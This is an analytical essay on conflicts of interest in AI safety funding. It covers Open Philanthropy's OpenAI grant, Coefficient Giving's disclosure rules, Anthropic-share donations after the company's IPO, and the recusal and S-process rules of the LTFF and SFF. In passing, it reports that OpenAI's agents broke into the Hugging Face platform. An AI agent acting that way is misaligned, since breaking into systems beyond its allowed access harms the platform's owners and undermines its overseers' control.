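In the best-known criticism of the grant, *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman objected mainly that Open Philanthropy was buying influence without a record that justified it, rather than that it had ties to the grantee.

Hoffman argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which grew out of it, took on work that required progressively better judgement. GiveWell began by choosing among existing charities, for which it needed only to be more discerning than other donors. Open Philanthropy then helped design new programs, which required judging untested plans. With OpenAI, it sought a say in running another organization without a specific plan for what to do there, implicitly claiming better judgement than the founders. According to Hoffman, each step relied on trust earned in the previous one, and nobody had gone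 back to check whether the earlier work had delivered the promised benefits. GiveWell tracked its impact by website visits and the money donors moved on its advice, which measure how much people trusted it. Hoffman compared this to a three-year-old who covers her own behavior chart with stickers and expects her parents to be proud.

The comparison is harsh on GiveWell, which based its predictions on randomized trials and which Hoffman himself thought did unusually well for a major funder. It fits AI safety better, because a randomized trial can't test the effect of a board seat. If Open Philanthropy was overconfident in its judgement, neither the grant nor its consequences were likely to reveal the mistake quickly.

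Hoffman wrote that nepotism was "not my central objection". In his view, people with shared values naturally become friends, and the relationships worried him only because he saw no clear and compelling case for the grant. This seems like the right way to weigh a personal tie. Readers have more cause to wonder about a friendship when the funder says it cannot communicate its full reasons than when the published reasons are strong enough to explain the decision. Hoffman also conceded that the grant was probably a small improvement and that insiders might know things that are hard to convey to outsiders.

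Hoffman was less convincing when he argued that buying a board seat contradicted Open Philanthropy's usual reluctance to let grantees depend on it. OpenAI's founders and other backers had pledged $1 billion, so the grant would not make OpenAI dependent in the way that MIRI, for instance, might become. He had a stronger point when he asked why Karnofsky was the right person for the seat, and why Open Philanthropy had not sought one for someone like Nick Bostrom or Stuart Russell, two academics known for their work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy did not compare candidates in its account of the grant.

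The defence is that a funder can't have influence or inside knowledge without being close to people. Open Philanthropy listed closeness among the advantages of its grant to OpenAI. Both organizations were in San Francisco, and it expected informal relationships between their staff to help them communicate. Researchers will report a problem to a board member they trust sooner than to a stranger. In 2017 few people knew much about both frontier AI research and catastrophic risk, and a rule against having friends at OpenAI would have excluded many of them.

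This is a decent argument that Karnofsky would be effective on the board, but a much weaker justification for a process in which his housemates may have advised on whether to make the grant. Open Philanthropy could have given that decision to someone else and still used all the relationships for the board work.

### The rules since 2017

Open Philanthropy moved to internal disclosure in August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI grant. It also removed most of the old public disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the basic case for a grant. Its reason was that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees.

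Disclosure intrudes on privacy, especially for a grantee who never agreed to have a relationship published. But before the change, the lack of a disclosure on a grant page was some evidence that there was no close tie. Afterwards, readers could not tell a grant with no ties from one with ties that only the staff knew about.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and mentees. The legal team reviews it and recommends a remedy. The mildest is to tell the other people who approve the grant. The team can also ask for an independent reviewer or have the investigator withdraw. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether someone else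 could reasonably do the review, and the risk of actual or apparent bias. Staff may face consequences at work for failing to disclose a conflict, but not for disclosing too much.

It is useful to apply these rules to the OpenAI grant:

| Situation in 2017 | What Open Philanthropy did | Coefficient Giving's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Director had close personal ties to the grantee's researchers | Disclosed them publicly, with no stated recusal | Investigators disclose such ties internally, and the legal team recommends a remedy |
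| Director joined the grantee's board | Made the seat central to the grant | Generally discourages board service, especially with grantees, but allows it under certain conditions |
| Advisors worked for the grantee | Disclosed it publicly, with no stated recusal | No separate public rule for outside advisors |

The rule on boards is the clearest departure from 2017. Coefficient now warns that a board member's duty of loyalty can conflict with a grantmaker's responsibilities, and encourages staff to consider becoming non-voting board observers or sending detailed feedback.

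That rule does not appear in the version of the policy on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025. The older version gave examples that the current one omits, including a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Under the older version, the legal team also listed "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps, whereas the team now "recommends" measures. The current text still mentions "required" steps, so the change may only be an edit for length.

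Neither version makes recusal automatic, even for a spouse. The legal team can therefore keep a knowledgeable person involved, but outsiders cannot see how often it does so. The rules on personal investments are stricter. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on important nonpublic information.

These rules all concern the private interests of staff, but the largest financial tie to an AI company belonged to the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient instead. A Coefficient grantmaker who owns no shares can still know which company the donors have invested in.

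### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who married Karnofsky, is its president. Anthropic announced its first major funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of SFF, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. The people behind two of AI safety's most important funders thus became early shareholders in Anthropic.

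Karnofsky wrote that he regularly began meetings by mentioning his conflict of interest if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. When a reader objected that one of his posts did not explicitly mention his wife's Anthropic shares, he added a disclosure of the shares and her OpenAI equity but declined to give the amount. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80 percent of the Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of the OpenAI equity. While he was considering work on safety standards for AI companies, he said the conflict might limit him to advice without formal power or keep him out of the area. He also pointed out that the companies' employees, who had a more direct conflict than his, would contribute to such standards anyway.

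He objected in particular to people assuming that he must agree with Anthropic on some issue because of his marriage, and he said this assumption had been wrong in more than one case. That is plausible, but general rules about conflicts of interest exist because outsiders can't check each case. A large pledge doesn't remove the financial interest either. Forbes estimated that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of Anthropic. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the unpledged fifth of that stake would be worth about $3.6 billion.

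Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. He later led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

### The size and form of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake

The most direct public account of the couple's stake comes from their spokesman, Mike Levine, who told the New York Times that they had transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. It may be Good Ventures or a separate body, so it is safer to say that the couple gave the stake away than that Good Ventures owns it.

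Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and reported that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns. A year later, the New York Times wrote that the stake would be worth billions. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November. Even if the stake was still worth only $500 million in February, it would have reached about $2.3 billion in November, ignoring dilution from new shares.

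Moskovitz had also been an observer on Anthropic's board. Coefficient now suggests that role to its staff as an alternative to board membership. An observer has no vote but can learn a great deal about the company.

In October 2026, Coefficient promised to donate AI company shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Because the nonprofit's name is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether that promise affects these Anthropic shares, or whether the nonprofit also funds AI safety work.

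### How a nonprofit's budget can follow a share price

Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, so AI safety groups have not depended mainly on AI shares so far. The coming donations are different. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and it gave the company's founders and employees a public market for their shares. A nonprofit that comments on Anthropic could come to depend on its share price in the following way:

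1. Founders and employees promise part of their wealth to charity. All seven founders have pledged 80 percent. The promises are percentages, so their dollar value rises and falls with the shares.
2. The donors sell shares or give them away. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares even before the IPO.
3. They choose charities themselves or ask an advisor such as Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy, both of which support AI safety groups.
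4. A nonprofit that expects these gifts hires researchers. It has to pay their salaries whatever happens to the shares.
5. If the price falls or the donors lose interest, the nonprofit must find other money or cut staff. Its managers know this when they decide what to publish about Anthropic.

The value of the founders' pledges can swing widely. Based on Forbes's estimate of the founders' holdings, the seven pledges together amount to about 10 percent of Anthropic. Transformer calculated that they were worth $37.8 billion at the February valuation. The same calculation gives about $177 billion at the end of the first day's trading and $101 billion at a company value of $1 trillion, which Nolan reported Anthropic was approaching nine days later.

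Suppose a hypothetical nonprofit has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from people giving away Anthropic shares. If the company's value falls from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion and the gifts shrink in proportion, the nonprofit loses $2.6 million, about a quarter of its budget. This exposure to the share price is serious, but it gives the nonprofit very little reason to protect the price by softening a report. Even a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost the nonprofit only $60,000 a year.

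If the same report led half of the donors to give elsewhere, the nonprofit would lose $3 million. The managers therefore have much more reason to worry about offending donors than about moving the market, and this would be true of a private company's staff as well. The IPO mainly increases the amount of money at risk.

The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hurt AI safety nonprofits that had counted on promised grants from its founder's Future Fund, according to Transformer. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic staff would be safer because nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned shares. That protects money a charity has already received, but future gifts would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

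Anthropic also plans to give as a company. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value rose by that much and the board used this option, the fund would hold 7 percent of the company and its assets would more than double. Anthropic has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possible use of the fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a nonprofit that took its money would be taking money from Anthropic, a more direct tie than a gift from an employee.

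Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient. The argument is persuasive about future funding, but the example supports it only weakly, because most of Coefficient's money until then had come from a Facebook fortune. The example does illustrate a different problem. A donor with Anthropic shares might benefit from bad news about OpenAI, so a conflict of interest could make a nonprofit too harsh on one company as well as too gentle on another.

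### What donors and funders reply

Moskovitz and Tuna's main answer is that they gave the shares away. This removes the most obvious motive, since they no longer get richer when the share price rises. Their nonprofit still has more to spend when Anthropic does well, and people who have devoted their fortune to charity may care about its budget nearly as much as their own wealth. Sending shares to the Against Malaria Foundation is a better remedy, because that charity has no role in judging AI companies.

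Donors can also give without restrictions, so the recipient doesn't need approval for each project but still has to think about renewal. Unrestricted money can give the donor influence too. Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI mainly for the influence it expected to gain, although the grant was for general support.

A third reply is to bring in more donors. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it described a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to working with several (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. More donors should help with blind spots if they think independently, but they will reduce financial risk much less if most of them own the same stock. Anthropic employees, for example, might disagree about every grant and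 still all have less to give if their shares lost value.

They may not disagree much, either. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, warned that the new money would strengthen a worldview that many donors and recipients already share.

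Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejected the label "Anthropic Foundation" for his organization. He told Smith that it lacks the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic's donors are a group of individuals whose plans he can't predict. But Smith described Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organizations likely to handle the new philanthropy. Berger put that philanthropy at roughly $40 billion a year across all causes, based on an outside estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in 2026. An advisor that hopes to attract some of the new money has a reason to stay on good terms with potential donors even before they give.

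Recipients have different policies on donations from AI companies and their staff. METR turns down donations from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy requires external reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits best suited to do those reviews.

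### Evidence that the ties changed grants or findings

There is little public evidence that these ties affected funding decisions. The OpenAI grant is the clearest case in which people with close ties to a grantee may have influenced a large decision, but the choice of OpenAI has a good alternative explanation. Open Philanthropy had named two suitable organizations, OpenAI and DeepMind, and because Google owned DeepMind, a charitable grant could plausibly secure a board seat only at OpenAI. The ties might still have affected the size of the grant or Open Philanthropy's confidence in it, but Open Philanthropy did not publish enough for anyone to check.

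Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal would be consistent with her accusation, but Coefficient might also refuse because its staff thought protests were ineffective or preferred other groups. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how Coefficient treated similar groups that did not threaten Anthropic.

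These ties have not silenced criticism in general, however. On the day of the IPO, Moskovitz said publicly that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down and stop racing, which someone trying to raise the value of the shares would be unlikely to say. Several safety researchers also broke with Anthropic before the IPO. Steven Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. These examples are weaker evidence about nonprofits that are hoping for a large gift from Anthropic's staff, and most of that money has yet to arrive.

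A conflict of interest can have an effect without anyone rewriting a finding. A funder can choose groups whose conclusions it expects to like, and a nonprofit can decide to study a less awkward subject. Neither leaves an altered report for a critic to find. Coefficient could look for such effects because it lists its investigators' ties and sometimes requires an independent reviewer for the same grant. If investigators with ties regularly rated those grants higher than the independent reviewers did, that would suggest either bias or better information, and the grantees' later performance might help show which.

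## How two grant funds handle applications from friends and colleagues

Coefficient Giving can ask a second staff member to review a grant when the first is too close to the applicant, but a small fund may have nobody else who understands the proposal. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was often in this position, and its managers argued about when someone with a tie to an applicant should abstain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead gives each of about a dozen recommenders influence over a share of the money, which limits how much any one of them can steer to a friend.

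The LTFF started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grantmaking program at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). By the time its closure was announced in 2026, it had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Most grants were small, such as a few months' pay for a student moving into AI safety. In mid-2020 the fund had five managers, who together handled about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, as a former chair recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

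According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund was meant to rely on part-time managers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, such as research or running an organization. Such people hear early about promising newcomers, often because they work or live with them.

### The draft policy of 2020

In *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund*, Habryka (2020) asked the public to comment on rules he had written with other managers and CEA staff. The managers expected to make a significant fraction of their grants to people and organizations they already knew, so they wanted to let few ties block a grant or disqualify a manager from voting. In return, they would be very open about their ties.

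| Tie between manager and applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Substantial relationship that ended over a year ago | Public disclosure if the manager votes and the grant goes ahead |
| Partner of the manager's partner | The same |
| Housemates | The same |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant | The same |
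| Close friendship or a significant joint project | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

Habryka gave rough definitions. A relationship was substantial if it lasted more than two weeks or three dates. Close friends were people who spent about four hours a month together, alone or in small groups. A joint project was significant if it involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work.

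CEA was also drafting a policy for all its funds, which the LTFF's rules would supplement. The CEA draft barred managers from voting for their own organization, defined to include any employer from the past year and any organization that employed a manager's partner. The LTFF draft was looser about partners, requiring only disclosure. The stricter rule presumably applied, but a manager who read only the LTFF draft would not have known that.

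### Objections from both sides

Several readers thought the draft was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves over close friendships and active collaborations, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given project, and they were the most likely to have ties to it. He said the whole team could spend only about an hour together on each grant. If the expert withdrew, the others would either take the expert's word for it or drop the grant, and applicants would lose out for having worked with a grantmaker. He preferred to have the other managers collect more references and veto grants that seemed to result from a friendship.

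Critics answered that a recused manager could still brief the others, who would then investigate and vote. One contrasted this with the US Supreme Court, where a recused judge stays out of the debate as well as the vote. The same critic warned that the policy would achieve nothing if the conflicted manager still made the decision in practice.

Habryka was probably right that an hour is too little to pass on years of knowledge. But if the other managers can only rely on their trust in the expert, they do so whether or not the expert votes. Recusal at least requires someone who isn't the applicant's friend to take responsibility for the grant.

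Another reader objected to the comparison with Open Philanthropy, which had stopped publishing most of its staff's ties. The reader argued that Open Philanthropy advised a few wealthy people who could ask for private details, while the LTFF's donors were more like shareholders in a public company, who depend on what it publishes.

Other readers thought the draft required too much disclosure. They worried that people would not apply if the fund might publish details of a brief relationship from years before. One suggested letting applicants ask for a particular manager's recusal, which would make publication unnecessary. Others proposed a small private board to decide hard cases, but Habryka feared that a board with little time would just diffuse responsibility, leaving nobody accountable.

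The draft also gave little protection to applicants whom a manager disliked. It advised managers to consider disclosing a past quarrel or a rival project, but did not require disclosure. The fund did not publish rejections, so Habryka planned no conflict statements for them. He admitted that this left a significant number of decisions without accountability.

### The rules EA Funds later used

About two years later, the director of EA Funds posted the beta version of an internal policy that nearly reversed the draft. Fund managers were now supposed to recuse themselves by default from the discussion and the vote when an applicant was a close friend, housemate or close colleague. A conflicted manager would tell the fund's chair about the tie, without having to say what kind it was, and give up access to the evaluation document so that the other managers could write freely. The others could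 still ask the manager for information, as they would ask a referee.

EA Funds made an exception for cases like the ones Habryka had worried about. If an applicant lived with the only person who understood the research, EA Funds would first try to send the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation, but the chair and director had to discuss extra precautions first.

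The new policy did not require public disclosure, so if a friend voted for a grant under the exception, the public report did not have to mention it. Habryka had offered donors openness in exchange for fewer recusals, while EA Funds now required more recusal but offered less openness. I expect recusal to protect against bias better than disclosure does, but donors could not check that it happened.

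Practice seems to have been somewhat looser than the written policy. One manager said they always recused themselves for romantic relationships, very likely would for shared housing or employment, and probably would for close friends. The next director called this consistent with the policy and added that EA Funds often suggested a partial recusal, in which the manager joined the discussion but did not vote. The director also said the beta was still the latest version of the policy and promised to publish a polished one at some point.

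Because the LTFF is closing, these rules matter mainly for its last grants. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and promises quarterly reports with sample explanations of its grants. The launch announcement does not mention a conflict of interest policy.

### What one friendly score can do

According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023), one fund manager, the principal investigator, studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but it rose to 2.9 in 2023 because money was short. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications. Managers based their scores on overall judgement rather than written criteria, and a rejected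 applicant later complained about this.

Suppose three managers consider an application and one of them is a friend of the applicant. The figures here are invented.

| Case | Conflicted manager | Second manager | Third manager | Average | Result at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend votes | +5 | +2 | +2 | 3.0 | Funded |
| Friend votes, slightly less keen | +4 | +2 | +2 | 2.7 | Rejected |
| Friend recused | none | +2 | +2 | 2.0 | Rejected |
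| Friend does not vote but persuades the others | none | +3 | +3 | 3.0 | Funded |
| A manager with a grudge votes | −5 | +5 | +5 | 1.7 | Rejected |

The difference between a score of +4 and +5 decides the first two cases, though managers did not take much care in choosing between the two scores. Zhang and Parikh explain that they mostly tried to judge whether a grant would reach the threshold, and scored less precisely when the answer was clear.

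More generally, suppose a friend gives +5 and *k* other managers give scores that average *a*. The grant passes a threshold *T* if

*a* > *T* − (5 − *T*)/*k*

A friend's vote has less influence when the threshold is higher or more managers vote. If the friend gives a 5 and the threshold is 2.9, the application passes if one other manager gives a little over 0.8. Two others must average more than 1.85, and four must average about 2.4. At the old threshold of 2.0, two others would have needed to average just over 0.5.

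Full recusal would have stopped the grant in this example. Partial recusal is a weaker protection because the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before scoring, so an investigator who is a friend of the applicant can affect the result without voting.

A hostile manager has even more influence than a friendly one, because −5 is much further from the threshold than +5 is. In the last case, the application falls below the threshold despite two perfect scores.

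### Sempere's look at the 2018 and 2019 grants

None of this shows whether the LTFF's grants were good. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) seems to be the first public attempt to find out. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done this. He looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Both rounds came with more informative write-ups than the fund's first two, which different managers had run. The April round was large, with 21 grantees and $875,150 in grants (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

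Sempere searched for each grant recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant. He mostly worked alone and aimed to get 80 percent of the value of a full evaluation in 20 percent of the time.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
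| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total evaluated | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. They were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money he might have evaluated. He also left out grants that people had discussed with him in private without expecting an evaluation. He did not say which grants he had skipped or what the ties were.

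Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. Of the 23 grants he evaluated, 11 (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. His lower figure would fit if the total included the five grants he skipped, since 11 of 28 is 39 percent. If all the skipped grants and all those with very little information had succeeded, the rate would be 79 percent. This range is too wide to tell whether the managers had chosen well. Sempere found the outcome intuitively disappointing, but thought it might also mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

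When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so missing information was not a reliable sign of failure either. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better, which suggests that a track record is useful evidence even when a manager knows the applicant personally.

Sempere published only two of the individual evaluations. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its real value depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he could not measure. The other was of a community center in Moscow that had received $50,000. Its organizer reported that the grant had kept it going until it became financially independent. Sempere found the center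 difficult to evaluate from outside Russia and relied heavily on that report.

Sempere showed the full version to some of the fund's current managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his judgements were speculative and might be wrong. These are good reasons, particularly when the grantee is an individual. But donors got only the totals, without the details he gave the managers whose choices he was judging. Sempere could have published the reasoning without names, though in a field this small many readers would have guessed who the grantees were.

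He was not a complete outsider, since he had ties that led him to skip some grants and he later gave Zhang and Parikh feedback on their account of the fund. Commenters also warned that the LTFF of 2021 was quite different from that of 2018, so even a clear verdict on the old grants would have been weak evidence about the new managers.

### Giving What We Can's assessment

Giving What We Can is an effective altruism organization that advises donors. It assesses grantmakers and sends money to the ones it trusts. From 2023, its fund for reducing catastrophic risks relied on two grantmakers, the LTFF and a fund at Longview Philanthropy, both of which are now closing.

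Giving What We Can declined to extend its favorable view of the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund because the team was new and the scope had changed (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). The LTFF's managers agreed, and chose a new name partly because they thought the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If so, an assessment of a fund like this no longer applies once those people leave.

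Giving What We Can has had trouble finding replacements. It approached eight potential evaluators for assessment in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. Giving What We Can has agreed with EA Funds to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, and until then it has no AI safety grantmaker to recommend.

Larger funders had also, in effect, judged the LTFF by funding it. Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40 percent of the fund's money, and in 2023 it switched to giving $2 for every $1 from other donors. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, more than two-thirds of what the LTFF gave away in that round.

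### SFF's separate budgets

About $29 million of SFF's 2025 grants went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SFF's method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve recommenders, which worked roughly like this:

1. Each recommender enters a curve for every applicant they want to fund, showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. The first $50,000 might save a project, for example, and the fifth might pay for nicer offices.
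2. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to defer to each.
3. Software simulates how the money would flow. Each recommender's share goes to the applicants whose next dollar that recommender values most.
4. The recommenders discuss their differences and adjust their curves, and Tallinn can change the final amounts.

The S-process can fund a project that an averaged score would reject. Suppose three recommenders each control $300,000. Ana ranks a friend's project first and would give it $200,000, while the other two would give it nothing. The project gets $200,000 from Ana's share. If the LTFF's managers had scored the same project +5, 0 and 0, the average would have been 1.7 and they would have turned it down.

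This makes it easier for a friend to get a grant through. But favoring a friend leaves Ana only $100,000 for everyone else she believes in, whereas an LTFF manager who gave a friend +5 could still give a stranger +5. Ana also cannot spend the other two shares, and Tallinn can reduce hers if he stops trusting her.

SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2024 it included a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, but this accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended.

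Recommenders could object publicly to a grant, but they could not stop it. In 2024, Charter Cities Institute was the only grantee with public objections. Two recommenders disendorsed its grant, and it still received $119,000.

The 2024 announcement contains no recusal rule and no list of recommenders' ties to applicants. Six of the twelve recommenders were anonymous, so outsiders could not look for such ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists only three anonymous recommenders, and the named ones include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, which had received $54,000 in the previous round. Lightcone Infrastructure, whose team helped develop the S-process software, was to receive $513,500 in 2024. None of this shows favoritism, and Tallinn presumably knows who his recommenders are. But the protection against their biases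 depends heavily on him, because he decides how much money each can direct.

Some money also goes out before the recommenders have finished, through quick grants from other people called speculation grantors. Such a grant normally also qualifies the applicant for the full round. If the recommenders later want to give less, the applicant keeps the larger amount. In 2024 a lab at the Australian National University got a speculation grant of $480,000, although the recommenders ended up supporting only $32,000. Such grants exceeded the recommendations by $850,000 in total, and this lab accounted for more than half of that.

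### What SFF's recommenders complain about

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times. After the first, in 2021, he wrote in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that he worried about effective altruism becoming an "insider-biased system". His more recent complaints are mostly about time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recommenders in the latest round were supposed to spend 30 hours on over 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. He spent more than 30 hours, and in some past rounds several times more, but still felt he had far too little time, even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before.

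In practice, recommenders skim most applications, and at least one recommender investigates each application. I still suspect time pressure favors applicants the recommenders already know, because they can judge a familiar group in nine minutes but may need an afternoon for an unfamiliar one.

Another recommender from that round argues in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work was poorly divided and that nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Most recommenders were new to the job, got little training, and by default lacked the information about organizations that professional grantmakers have. Relying on temporary recommenders should make SFF less insular than a fund with permanent staff, but it has these drawbacks, and a newcomer without records or training may end up asking the same few insiders for their opinion.

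Mowshowitz considered these criticisms valid, though he still viewed SFF positively overall. A third recommender also endorsed the criticisms and mentioned a greater concern, which they had not yet written about because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy.

### The LTFF's last money

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, also runs on the S-process. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that the platform drops the requirement that evaluators look at every application, and lets them keep their assessments from one round to the next. Most evaluators are named, and by default every participating funder can see how each one ranks the applicants. Funders can therefore notice if an evaluator keeps favoring friends, provided they know who the friends are. The public cannot see the rankings, and nobody can veto another funder's grants.

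Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for work that SFF's recommenders found too large for the time they had. It also gives even evaluators with no ties to applicants a reason to please funders.

The LTFF plans to spend much of its remaining money through the platform. Its managers have set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, and Habryka expects about $2 million from the fund in the platform's first round. He was an LTFF manager, and he and the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, are both evaluators on the platform. Lightcone waived its usual 5 percent fee on the LTFF's contribution, about $100,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved of the waiver but thought the choice of recipients mattered more, since many of them would be friends and former colleagues of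 the people choosing. The commenter considered this inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

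## Attempts to build an independent charity evaluator for AI safety

GiveWell recommends a small number of global health charities, mainly on evidence from randomized trials, and publishes its calculations so that donors can check them and change the assumptions. AI safety has no lasting equivalent. Large funders assess organizations before giving, but for their own purposes, and they publish little of their reasoning. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can assesses evaluators, not individual charities.

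Several people have tried to evaluate AI safety organizations independently. Most produced a single article or a few weeks' work, but one continued for six years.

### Larks's reviews, 2016 to 2021

From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous author called Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organizations for donors. Larks had a background in institutional investment and compared the job to analyzing companies for investors. He wanted to judge what each organization had produced that year and compare that output with its budget.

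For the 2021 edition, Larks read a large number of papers, most of them technical, and wrote a few sentences on what each one did and whether he found it convincing. He also asked the organizations about their finances and staff changes. To see how urgently a group needed money, he divided its cash and pledges by its next annual budget. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2 million a year, enough for 1.2 years. He was skeptical of appeals from groups that wanted much more than 18 months' spending in the bank.

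He never turned any of this into a score. Readers got the financial figures and his opinion of individual papers, but they had to trust his overall judgment of which groups achieved the most with their money.

Larks relied mainly on public information, partly by choice. He thought inside information always favors people the evaluator is socially close to, and that funders who bet on brilliant individuals risk overfunding good talkers and their own friends. He thought people who know a new group well should fund it at first, and a wider pool of donors should take over once the group has a record that outsiders can check. Relying on public information favored established organizations that published a lot. It worked badly for evaluating outreach and secret research, which MIRI had made its default in 2018.

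His distance from the funders let him write things a grantee might have kept quiet about. He looked up the PhD students chosen for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Judging by the abstracts of their papers, over half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told him that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community. He also observed that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had taken its money or might want to.

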